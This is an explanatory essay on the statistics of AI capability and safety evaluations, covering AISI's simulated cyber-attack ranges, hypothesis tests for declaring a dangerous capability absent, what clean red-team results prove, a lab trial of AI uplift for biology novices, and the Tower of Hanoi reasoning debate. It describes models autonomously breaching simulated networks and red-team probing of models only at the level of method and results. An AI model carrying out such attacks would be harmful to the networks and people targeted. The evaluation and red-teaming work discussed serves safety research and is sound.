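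The steps are probably not equally hard, though. If Opus 4.6 had the same chance of success at every step it reached, an average of 16 steps would imply a success rate of about 95% per step, and it should have finished roughly one attempt in five. The chance of ten failures in a row would then be about 9%. Opus 4.6 may have been a little unlucky, but it is at least as likely that some of the later steps are much harder than the early ones. A July post, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, describes such a pattern. GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI adds that a stall alone does not show whether the model lacks the skill for the next step or is losing track of a long task.

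Mythos Preview may also have run out of tokens. AISI found that it was still making progress as it approached the limit of 100 million, and expected a larger budget to produce better results. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's research paper on the two ranges, reports that seven earlier models performed steadily better with each multiplication of the computing budget, without levelling off. The success rates above therefore apply to a budget of 100 million tokens. An attempt that was still advancing when the tokens ran out is weak evidence that the model could not do the next step, much weaker than an attempt that was stuck in the same place for half the budget.

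### Testing for absence

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* proposes a one-sided hypothesis test for the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The tester chooses a threshold, such as a 10% success rate, and starts by assuming that the model's rate is at least that high. She may conclude that the rate is lower only if the results would be unlikely under that assumption. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the capability is absent, much as Miotti and Wasil wanted.

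To conclude that the model's success rate is below 10%, with the usual 5% allowance for error, she needs 29 attempts with no successes. Ten attempts are too few even if they all fail, because ten failures exclude only rates above 26%.

The test can also fail to clear a model that is well below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 1% will succeed at least once in 29 attempts about a quarter of the time, and the tester then cannot declare the capability absent. A power curve plots the probability that she reaches the correct conclusion against the model's true rate. Here that probability is 75% at a rate of 1% and only 23% at a rate of 5%. She can raise these probabilities by making more attempts and tolerating a few successes. If she makes 61 attempts and accepts up to two successes, her risk of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold is still under 5%, but a model with a 1% rate now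 passes 98% of the time.

She may need fewer than sixty-one attempts. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, which lets the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After each attempt, she divides the probability of the results so far at a high success rate by their probability at a low one. Suppose the two rates are 10% and 1%. Each failure multiplies this ratio by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, and each success multiplies it by 10. If she stops when the ratio falls below one in twenty, 32 straight failures are enough, but a single success along the way means she needs 24 more failures. Testing a model with a 1% success rate would take around forty attempts on average. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi estimate that the sequential test reduces the number of attempts by up to 40% when the capability is truly absent.

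The stopping rule has to be part of the design. Suppose a tester using the ordinary test plans 29 attempts, sees one success, and then extends the test to 46 attempts, where one success would be acceptable. Each test alone has an error rate below 5%, but a model at the threshold now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 4.7% to 7.2%. Further extensions raise it again. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem for a different quantity, the probability that the next session with a system will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. Its upper bound on that probability stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can keep testing until the bound is low enough.

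Testing for several capabilities at once also raises the chance of error. If a model sits exactly at the threshold for ten unrelated capabilities, and the tester accepts a 5% risk of error on each, she has about a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by ten, which raises the required number of attempts without a success from 29 to 51 for each capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results had too few trials to support the policy claims based on them.

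### The weight of a clean result

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks a related question about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful answers. Here the trials are usually different prompts rather than repeated attempts at one task. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 adversarial prompts, the number in a well-known benchmark. Kaur measures the strength of this evidence with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result would be at two different rates of harmful answers.

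A model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers to 520 prompts, and a model with half that rate, 0.05%, has a 77% chance. The ratio is 0.77, so after a clean result, someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 44%. Harm is so rare at both rates that 520 prompts would often miss it. A clean result is much stronger evidence when the two rates are 1% and 0.5%. A model with the higher rate should produce about five harmful answers in 520, and it has only a 0.5% chance of producing none. The ratio is now about 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%.

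So the same clean result is strong evidence about common harms but very weak evidence about rare ones. Kaur calculates that a regulator who began with even odds, and regarded releasing an unsafe model as a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, would need 915 clean prompts when the suspected rate is 1% and about 92,000 when it is 0.01%. For harms much rarer than that, Kaur thinks developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

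A more skilful procedure can provide as much evidence as many prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, which would take about 4,400 prompts at the 0.1% rate. The 90% is the campaign's sensitivity, and Kaur wants testers to measure it on a model known to have the capability. The 10% matters just as much, because testers would learn very little from the failure of a campaign that succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones.

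Kaur is affiliated with APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group. Kaur's paper and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's are both recent, so other researchers have had little time to test their recommendations. The calculations are less open to doubt. Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary and traces the central bound to a 1983 paper, and anyone can check the figures with a calculator. But someone using the method has to defend the two harm rates, which Kaur assumes for illustration and developers have seldom measured.

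### A hard task, a weak model or a bad run

These calculations all treat the trials as independent. Ten attempts at The Last Ones may be independent in the narrow sense that nothing carries over from one to the next, but they share a prompt, a harness and a network, and a flaw in any of these would affect all ten. They also provide no direct evidence about other networks, however many times AISI repeats them. AISI gives this as its reason for treating results from its few ranges as weaker evidence than results from its larger set of short tasks.

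Sets of many tasks have a milder version of the problem. In its July comparison, AISI made 350 attempts, five at each of 70 short tasks. But a model that fails a task once is more likely than usual to fail it again, so a second attempt adds less information than a new task would. The standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. If ρ were 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, AISI's 350 attempts would give as much information as about 117 independent ones. Attempts in a red-team campaign depend on each other even more. Kaur argues that a hundred prompts from an expert, each based on the last reply, count as one trial.

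An unchanged model can also give different answers to the same questions. Xu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 200 mathematics problems twice, with the program set to always choose the most probable next token, which should remove the randomness. On the second run, the model failed 9 problems it had solved before and solved 6 it had failed. Someone who believed it had been trained between the runs would have reported that it had both learned and forgotten. Most of the variation came from the way servers process many requests together. When Xu and colleagues sent the requests one at a time, the share of problems whose result changed between runs fell from 8% to 2%.

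If a model attempts each task only once, nobody can tell this kind of noise from a lack of ability. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) studies this problem in coding agents, which are models that edit and test software through a harness. It distinguishes three causes of failure. A hard issue is one that most models fail, and a person should take it over. A weak model fails many issues that others solve, and a stronger model should replace it. In a bad run, the model fails an issue that it solves on other attempts, so it is enough to try again.

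Separating the causes requires several runs of several models, so Shi and Assunção used public records of two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which had each attempted 522 software issues at least four times. The difficulty of the issue accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between runs of the same model on the same issue accounted for 42%. Only 4.6% came from some issues suiting one model better than the other. Both models are old and fairly weak, and Shi and Assunção call this part of the work a pilot, so the shares may be quite different for current systems. But if differences between runs account for anything like 42% of the variation in current systems too, a single failed run is poor evidence that a model cannot solve an issue.

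A tester can sometimes find the cause of a failure in the log. Shi and Assunção tested whether simple programs could at least recognise a failing run from its record, using 3,492 runs by seven more recent models. Given the records of the first part of one failed run and one successful one, the programs picked out the failure about 62% of the time. A score based only on how many other models had failed the same issue did so 92% of the time. Once the researchers accounted for the issue and the model, the record added no measurable information.

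Shi and Assunção also warn against reading too much into one model's success where another failed. Suppose model A has a 70% chance of solving each issue and model B has a 60% chance. At least one of them will solve 88% of the issues, even though B has no strengths that A lacks. Two attempts by A would solve 91%. Among the seven real models, the best solved 76.8% of the issues and at least one model solved 86.8%. They found that chance alone could produce a gap of that size.

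### A harder range and a clearer result

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a range with much stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 of 11. AISI excluded GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt because an unrelated infrastructure fault cut it short. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt.

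Twelve successes in twelve attempts put the true success rate above 78% with 95% confidence. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had twelve attempts, a separation this complete would occur by chance less than one time in a million. A few attempts are enough to detect a difference this large, but not the smaller difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview, at 30% and 60%.

The twelve successes in twelve attempts were on a somewhat easier task than the one AISI designed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats, including that no security team was watching the network and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, its failures are slightly stronger evidence that it can't do the task.

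Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for those failures if the model could usually do the task. The range can be solved, since two other models solved it. AISI had switched off the safeguards on all three models, so a filter that blocked requests was not the cause. The remaining explanations are that GPT-5.6 Sol was too weak for the task in this setup, or that the setup suited it badly. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports AISI's caution that the model might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different configuration. Further attempts in the same setup could not show whether it would.

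## A laboratory trial with 153 novices: when a study is too small

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research non-profit, gave 153 beginners eight weeks in a biology laboratory. Half could use AI models as well as the internet, and half had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with models completed the main set of tasks, and 5 of the 76 without. This is weak evidence that the models were no help, because there were only nine successes altogether and a trial of this size would usually have missed even a doubling of the success rate.

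### The trial and its results

The participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and about four in five were undergraduates. The researchers gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, then randomly assigned them to the two groups. Both groups could use search engines, textbooks and YouTube. The model group could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how. The scorers did not know which group each sample came from.

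The trial had five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers split that work into separate exercises, simplified some of them and used low-risk materials. The primary endpoint, the outcome they had registered in advance as the main test, was completing all three "core" tasks. Results on the individual tasks were secondary.

| Outcome | Success with models | Success with internet only |
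|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, and the model group also finished that task about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell culture widened to 80% against 62%, which was significant. They did not correct for testing several outcomes, so this result deserves some caution.

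Some participants barely used the models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Those who used the models more did not do measurably better at cell culture. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Whether poor prompting counts as a flaw in the test depends on the capability claim. A participant who never learned to ask good questions gave the models a poor test of whether they could guide a novice through the work. But if the claim is that novices succeed more often when they have these models, that participant's difficulties are part of what the trial measured.

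### What forecasters expected

By early 2025, models were outperforming biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026) by one of the trial's authors. Many people therefore expected the models to help in the laboratory too.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people after the trial had begun but before the results were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports median forecasts of 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with models. The 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, expected 8% and 16%. The 17 virologists, who knew the most about the laboratory work, expected 30% and 40% and were furthest from the result.

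The models helped less than forecasters expected, but the tasks were also harder than they expected, since even the internet group did about half as well as the median forecast predicted. A forecaster who was wrong only about how hard the tasks were for beginners would have no reason to lower her opinion of the models.

After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters estimated again the probability that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A modest change seems right, given how little a trial of this size can detect.

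### How large an effect the trial could detect

Suppose the models made no difference and the same nine people would have succeeded in either group. If we reassigned all the participants to the groups at random, at least four of those nine would end up in the model group 76% of the time. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they have no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%. With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 to reach significance.

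Suppose that the models really do double the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The model group would then have about ten successes on average, which is too few for a significant result. But chance variation in either group would still make the result significant about 29% of the time. This percentage is the trial's statistical power against a doubling, and it is the equivalent for a study of a test's sensitivity. A study's power depends on the size of the effect we are asking about, so it has no single value.

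Researchers usually aim for a power of at least 80%. With a 6.6% baseline, this trial reaches 80% only if the true success rate with models is about 22%, more than three times the baseline. Hong and colleagues call their trial underpowered. They did a similar calculation and got somewhat higher estimates of power, 36% if the models double the odds of success (a success rate of about 12%) and 73% if they triple the odds.

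From pilot simulations, the researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Their calculation was correct, but the internet group's success rate was about a third of what they had assumed. The table shows how much a lower baseline matters with groups of the same size.

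| Success with internet only | Success with models needed for 80% power | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% (planned) | 38% | 19 points | 2.0 |
| 12% (median forecast) | 30% | 18 points | 2.5 |
| 6.6% (observed) | 22% | 15 points | 3.3 |

As the baseline rate falls, the trial can detect a slightly smaller gap in percentage points, but the ratio between the two groups' rates has to be much larger. At the planned baseline, the trial would probably have detected a doubling of the rate. At the observed baseline, it would have needed roughly 280 people in each group to do that, nearly four times as many as it had.

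Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* makes the same point more simply. When only about 6% of people succeed, one or two lucky participants can change the result. More participants succeeded at the individual tasks, especially cell culture, so a difference was easier to detect there, but those results are less direct evidence about whether someone could do the whole job.

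### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

A significance test checks whether the data are surprising enough to reject the assumption that the models have no effect. If they are not, the models may have no effect, but many other effect sizes may also fit the data, and the confidence interval shows which ones. The estimated ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models that cut the success rate to a quarter and with models that more than double it.

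Someone might have begun with even odds between the models doubling the success rate and having no effect. If she knows only that the result was not significant, Bayes' rule lowers her probability of a doubling from 50% to about 42%. She can get a better estimate from the actual counts. Four successes against five are about 2.6 times as probable if the models have no effect as if they double the success rate, when we give each hypothesis the baseline success rate that best fits the counts. Her probability of a doubling then falls to about 28%. She should now doubt that the models double the success rate, but she is far from ruling it out.

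Calculating the trial's power to detect the observed difference would tell us nothing new about the trial or the models. Tanboga (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*, explains that power calculated from the observed effect is just the p-value in another form. A result exactly at the 5% threshold always has an observed power of about 50%, whatever the size of the study, and a result that misses the threshold has less. In this trial, observed power would be around 1%, because the model group did slightly worse than the internet group.

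The calculation also leads to a paradox, which Tanboga takes from the statisticians Hoenig and Heisey. Suppose two studies both find no significant effect, and we put more trust in the one with the higher observed power. That study will always have the lower p-value, so we would be treating stronger evidence of an effect as better proof that there is none.

Tanboga advises against calculating power once a trial is over, since the confidence interval already contains the information. But the power figures from Hong and colleagues are not circular, because they took the baseline from the data and calculated the power to detect effects of a chosen size, a doubling or tripling of the odds. These figures help explain why the trial missed so much and help in planning a larger one.

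### Testing whether an effect is small enough

For a safety decision, we want to know whether the models could be giving novices a worrying amount of help, and an equivalence test is better suited to this. It works like Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test for a missing capability, except that the researcher sets the threshold at the smallest effect that would matter instead of at a success rate. A full equivalence test checks for large effects in both directions, but here we only need to check whether the models make novices much better at building viruses, because making them worse isn't a safety concern.

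The estimated gap between the two success rates is −1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −9.9 to 6.9. If the smallest worrying effect is a gain of ten points, the trial rules it out, but it does not rule out a gain of five. It also does not rule out a doubling of the success rate, because the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62.

So the same result can be reassuring or inconclusive, depending on how much uplift to novices counts as meaningful. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on this threshold. Tanboga wants researchers to set it before they collect data, since otherwise they could choose one that gives the answer they prefer.

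For biosecurity, the ratio is probably the better measure. If a model doubles the success rate among people who attempt something dangerous, it doubles the expected number who succeed, whatever the rate was before. Real projects would be harder than these exercises, so the baseline would be lower, and a gap of a few percentage points in the laboratory would not carry over. Judged by the ratio, the trial's main result is inconclusive about moderate effects but counts against very large ones.

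Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the model group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters therefore judged that a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the risk.

### Combining the tasks

Because so few people completed all three core tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks, allowing for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They estimate that access to the AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value given the data and the assumptions, is 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at about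 86%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The researchers added this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would have been. But they tried several versions of the statistical model and got broadly similar estimates for the typical task. The analysis also makes sensible use of the data, because it draws on hundreds of task results instead of nine complete successes.

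The researchers also tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, and the same people worked on every task, so a few unusually able participants in one group could raise its results at many steps. A separate analysis of how far people got estimated the probability that the models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

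Together these results make a modest benefit more likely than none. They also show partial progress, and the same kind of evidence helped in assessing Opus 4.6 on the simulated network, because a yes-or-no endpoint leaves out most of what happened before it.

### OpenAI's earlier study and its threshold

What counts as a significant result had already been disputed two years earlier. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants wrote answers to five research tasks and did no laboratory work.

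On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without a correction for multiple comparisons.

This was the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, as in the example of testing a model for ten capabilities at once. OpenAI had five tasks, five measures and two groups of participants, which makes 50 comparisons. If it corrected for all 50, each result needed a p-value below 0.1%.

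Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that OpenAI had used the wrong correction. He argued that it is meant for researchers who search through many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. He thought OpenAI had made a real effect look like no effect, probably by accident.

The correction protects against false alarms, but it makes a small study much more likely to miss a real danger. With 25 people in each group, an ordinary one-sided test has almost an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large. If the significance threshold drops to 0.1%, that chance falls below 25%. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample could reveal only very large effects, and that in this field a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

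Marcus is right about the main question. A test of total accuracy needed no correction for 50 comparisons, and ideally it would have been the registered primary endpoint. Some of his other evidence is weaker. He cites a fourfold increase on one of the tasks, where 4 of 25 experts succeeded with GPT-4 and 1 of 25 without. But if those five experts would have succeeded with or without GPT-4, random assignment would still put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. He also compares the experts' improvement on all five tasks to five coin tosses landing the same way, but the same people did all five tasks, so the results aren't independent.

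A significant result would not have settled whether GPT-4 was dangerous either. OpenAI had no agreed standard for how many points on its scale would matter, and producing a better written answer falls far short of building a working weapon. Walsh (2024) suggested in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that OpenAI may have overstated its conclusion. He had the same concern about a study by the research organisation RAND, which looked only at people's ability to write a plan but concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack.

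Later studies with written tasks have found clearer effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices on a set of biology benchmarks, comparing those who had several models with those who had only the internet. According to Scale Labs, a partner in the study, the novices with models consistently did better than the internet group and beat trained experts on several benchmarks.

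This is consistent with the laboratory trial, which measured something different. A model can answer a written question for a novice, but in the laboratory the novice still has to keep cells alive. The written studies are good evidence that models help novices with the knowledge part of the work, and the laboratory trial is some evidence that knowledge was not the only obstacle.

### What the trial supports, and for how long

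We can fairly conclude from the trial that mid-2025 models did not give these novices a very large uplift. Four successes in 77 attempts is far too few to fit the 27% success rate that forecasters expected with models, or the 40.4% in the trial's own plan. This conclusion applies only to beginners with a few hours of training, working alone for eight weeks, and not to experts or people with better tools built around the models.

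The trial does not support the claim that the models gave no uplift. The interval for the main result is too wide, and the results on separate tasks and steps suggest a modest benefit.

The trial did not test whether later models help novices. Even some of the models it did include arrived late, with participants receiving GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, when only five sessions remained. Four leading models launched during the trial, according to METR's post, and the results came out six months after it ended.

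A finding of uplift would have stayed relevant for longer. If one generation of models clearly helps novices, the next probably will too, unless developers add safeguards, whereas a generation that doesn't help may be followed by one that does. Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation has a 20% chance of being the first to give a large uplift. Even if the original trial was perfect, the chance that at least one of the next three generations gives a large uplift is then 49%. Applying the 2025 result to a 2026 model therefore requires the auxiliary assumption that the new model is no more helpful than the old ones, and that assumption becomes less likely to hold with each release.

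The forecasters expected slow change: after seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of the model group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. But most of them had been wrong about the 2025 result, and Parry and colleagues note that benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. Only a new trial could show whether laboratory results have also improved.

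Active Site intends to repeat the trial, and the METR post proposes doing so about twice a year, with cheaper benchmark tests of each model in between. The post suggests that the somewhat higher risk a developer may then run for a few months may be tolerable if the developer can still tighten its safeguards when a trial finds a problem. This argument fails for a model that anyone can download, because its developer cannot take it back.

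The first trial cost $1.9 million. According to the post, most costs are fixed, so adding another model is straightforward. But testing two models separately with the same 153 people would mean dividing them into three groups of about 50, which would give each comparison even less power than before. The 2025 results can help the next team choose a better sample size. The internet group's success rate does not depend on which models are available, so the team can plan for a baseline nearer 7% than 19%.

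## Tower of Hanoi: when the test demands something else

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that AI models solved small versions of a puzzle almost every time but almost always failed slightly larger ones. They concluded that the models' reasoning collapses beyond a certain complexity. Critics replied that some of the puzzles had no solution and that others needed answers too long for a model to write. The critics were right about those puzzles, but the models had also failed puzzles with short solutions. Later experiments suggest that, on the Tower of Hanoi, the models usually had the right method but made mistakes in carrying it out.

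### Four puzzles of adjustable size

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom and the smallest at the top. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, she moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the middle peg, moves the largest to the third peg, and then moves the smaller ones on top. If the smaller stack takes M moves, the full stack takes 2M + 1. The shortest solution therefore has 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10.

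The other three puzzles can also be made larger without changing their rules. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of labelled blocks.

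The main subjects were reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. They included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" mode on, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program checked every move, and an attempt failed if it included an illegal one, but the solution did not have to be the shortest possible.

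Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly every puzzle with 5 disks and almost none with 8 or more. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18% of its attempts with 8 disks and collapsed at 9. Most models failed River Crossing with only three pairs of people, which takes 11 moves. The models also began to write less working as the puzzles approached the size at which they collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that current methods may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

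Solution length alone did not determine which puzzles were hard. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong by the fourth move of River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen few River Crossing examples in training. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), which uses the same four puzzles, treats three properties as limits on what a model can learn: solution length, the number of possible moves, and how local the effect of each move is.

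### Impossible crossings and long answers

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) was an early reply, and Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its clearest objection concerns River Crossing. When the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the Apple researchers tested models on such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure. An impossible puzzle has a sensitivity of zero, like a test with a broken tool. The later version of the Apple paper leaves these puzzles out, but calls them "less suitable" without saying that they were impossible.

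The failures with three to five pairs still count, because those puzzles can be solved. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested another reasoning model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, only on solvable versions. Gemini had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the version on which the Apple researchers' models had mostly failed. It also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

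The 100-pair version is easier than it sounds because two pairs can row across and one pair can row back until everyone has crossed, and nobody is ever without their own agent. This takes 197 crossings but almost no thought. With five pairs and a boat for three, few moves are safe and the solver has to search for them. Success with 100 pairs therefore shows that the model can keep up a simple pattern, but gives little evidence of whether it can search.

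Lawsen's second objection is that the longer Tower of Hanoi answers could not fit within the limit of 64,000 tokens. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13. Even 12 disks may have been too many, because the prompt told models to include the complete list of moves in their working as well as in the answer. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped all puzzles with more than 12 disks.

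The 64,000-token limit cannot explain the collapse at 8 disks, where a full solution takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit. Lawsen's first version seemed to explain it because it assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step. The tokens needed would then grow with the square of the number of moves, and models would reach the limit at 6 or 7 disks. Lawsen corrected the estimate after readers pointed out that models do not do this. Months later, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) still used the old formula to predict a limit of 7 or 8 disks, although the models in that study never ran out of space with 30,000 tokens.

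After the correction, Lawsen argued that the models had chosen to stop early. In one replication, a model had written that it would stop there to avoid making its answer too long. As the search for Vulcan showed, such an explanation counts only if its predictions hold up, and this one predicts answers that are correct up to the point where they stop. Shojaee and colleagues instead report that, with 8 disks, the first incorrect move typically came between moves 40 and 50. Some models may well have given up on the largest puzzles, but a decision to save space does not by itself explain a wrong move after 40 correct ones.

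Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether answer length explained the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at about 8 disks. Each answer was short, so the output limit did not cause those failures.

Lawsen's third objection was that models succeed when asked for a program instead of a list of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models were asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They wrote it with "very high accuracy" in fewer than 5,000 tokens, while listing every move would have taken about 330,000. Lawsen gives no accuracy figures and says there were too few trials for firm statistics. The program is also well known, so a model could have memorised it. But the result is still good evidence that these models can state the general solution.

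Shojaee and colleagues compare such a test to letting students use software in an exam that tests integration by hand. The comparison is fair if the claim is that a model can carry out a long procedure unaided. But if the claim is that the model understands how to solve the puzzle, requiring the full list of moves makes the test less sensitive.

Blocks World had a similar flaw. Lawsen notes that the prompt asked for the shortest solution, which can be much harder to find than any solution, while the scoring program accepted any correct one. A model that followed the instructions would have done extra work for no extra credit. The prompt in the later version of the Apple paper no longer asks for the shortest solution.

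### How small errors add up

As in AISI's simulated network attack, every step has to go right. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, whatever has happened before, it solves the n-disk puzzle without a mistake with probability

p^(2^n − 1)

| Disks | Moves | Flawless at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
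| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically zero | 2% | 66% |

If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its success rate on the whole puzzle falls from 97% with 5 disks to 2% with 12. A graph of these scores would look like a collapse, even though the model's accuracy per move is the same at every size.

A model with 99.9% accuracy per move would fail all 25 attempts at 12 disks about two-thirds of the time, so a score of zero there is hardly evidence that a model is less accurate than that. At 8 disks, the same model should succeed in about 19 of 25 attempts, so this error rate would not explain a score near zero.

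No other constant error rate fits Claude's results either. A model that solves 8 disks only 5% of the time should solve 5 disks about 70% of the time, but Claude was nearly perfect with 5. The position of the first mistakes is also evidence against a constant rate. If a model typically goes wrong between moves 40 and 50, it is about 98% accurate per move, and with that accuracy it would solve 5 disks only about half the time. Claude must have been less accurate per move on larger puzzles.

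Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that this comes from an accumulation of small errors rather than a breakdown of reasoning. They study tasks that repeat a simple operation many times, such as adding long numbers, reversing a list or moving disks. They too find that a constant, independent error rate fits the results poorly. In their account, small inaccuracies build up in the model's attention, the mechanism that picks out which earlier text matters for the next token, and the model makes a mistake when the accumulated error passes a threshold.

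Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, a noise rate, and q, roughly the number of different ways in which an answer can go wrong. If q is 2, a value chosen here to keep the formula simple, then for a task of length c it becomes

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (rc²))

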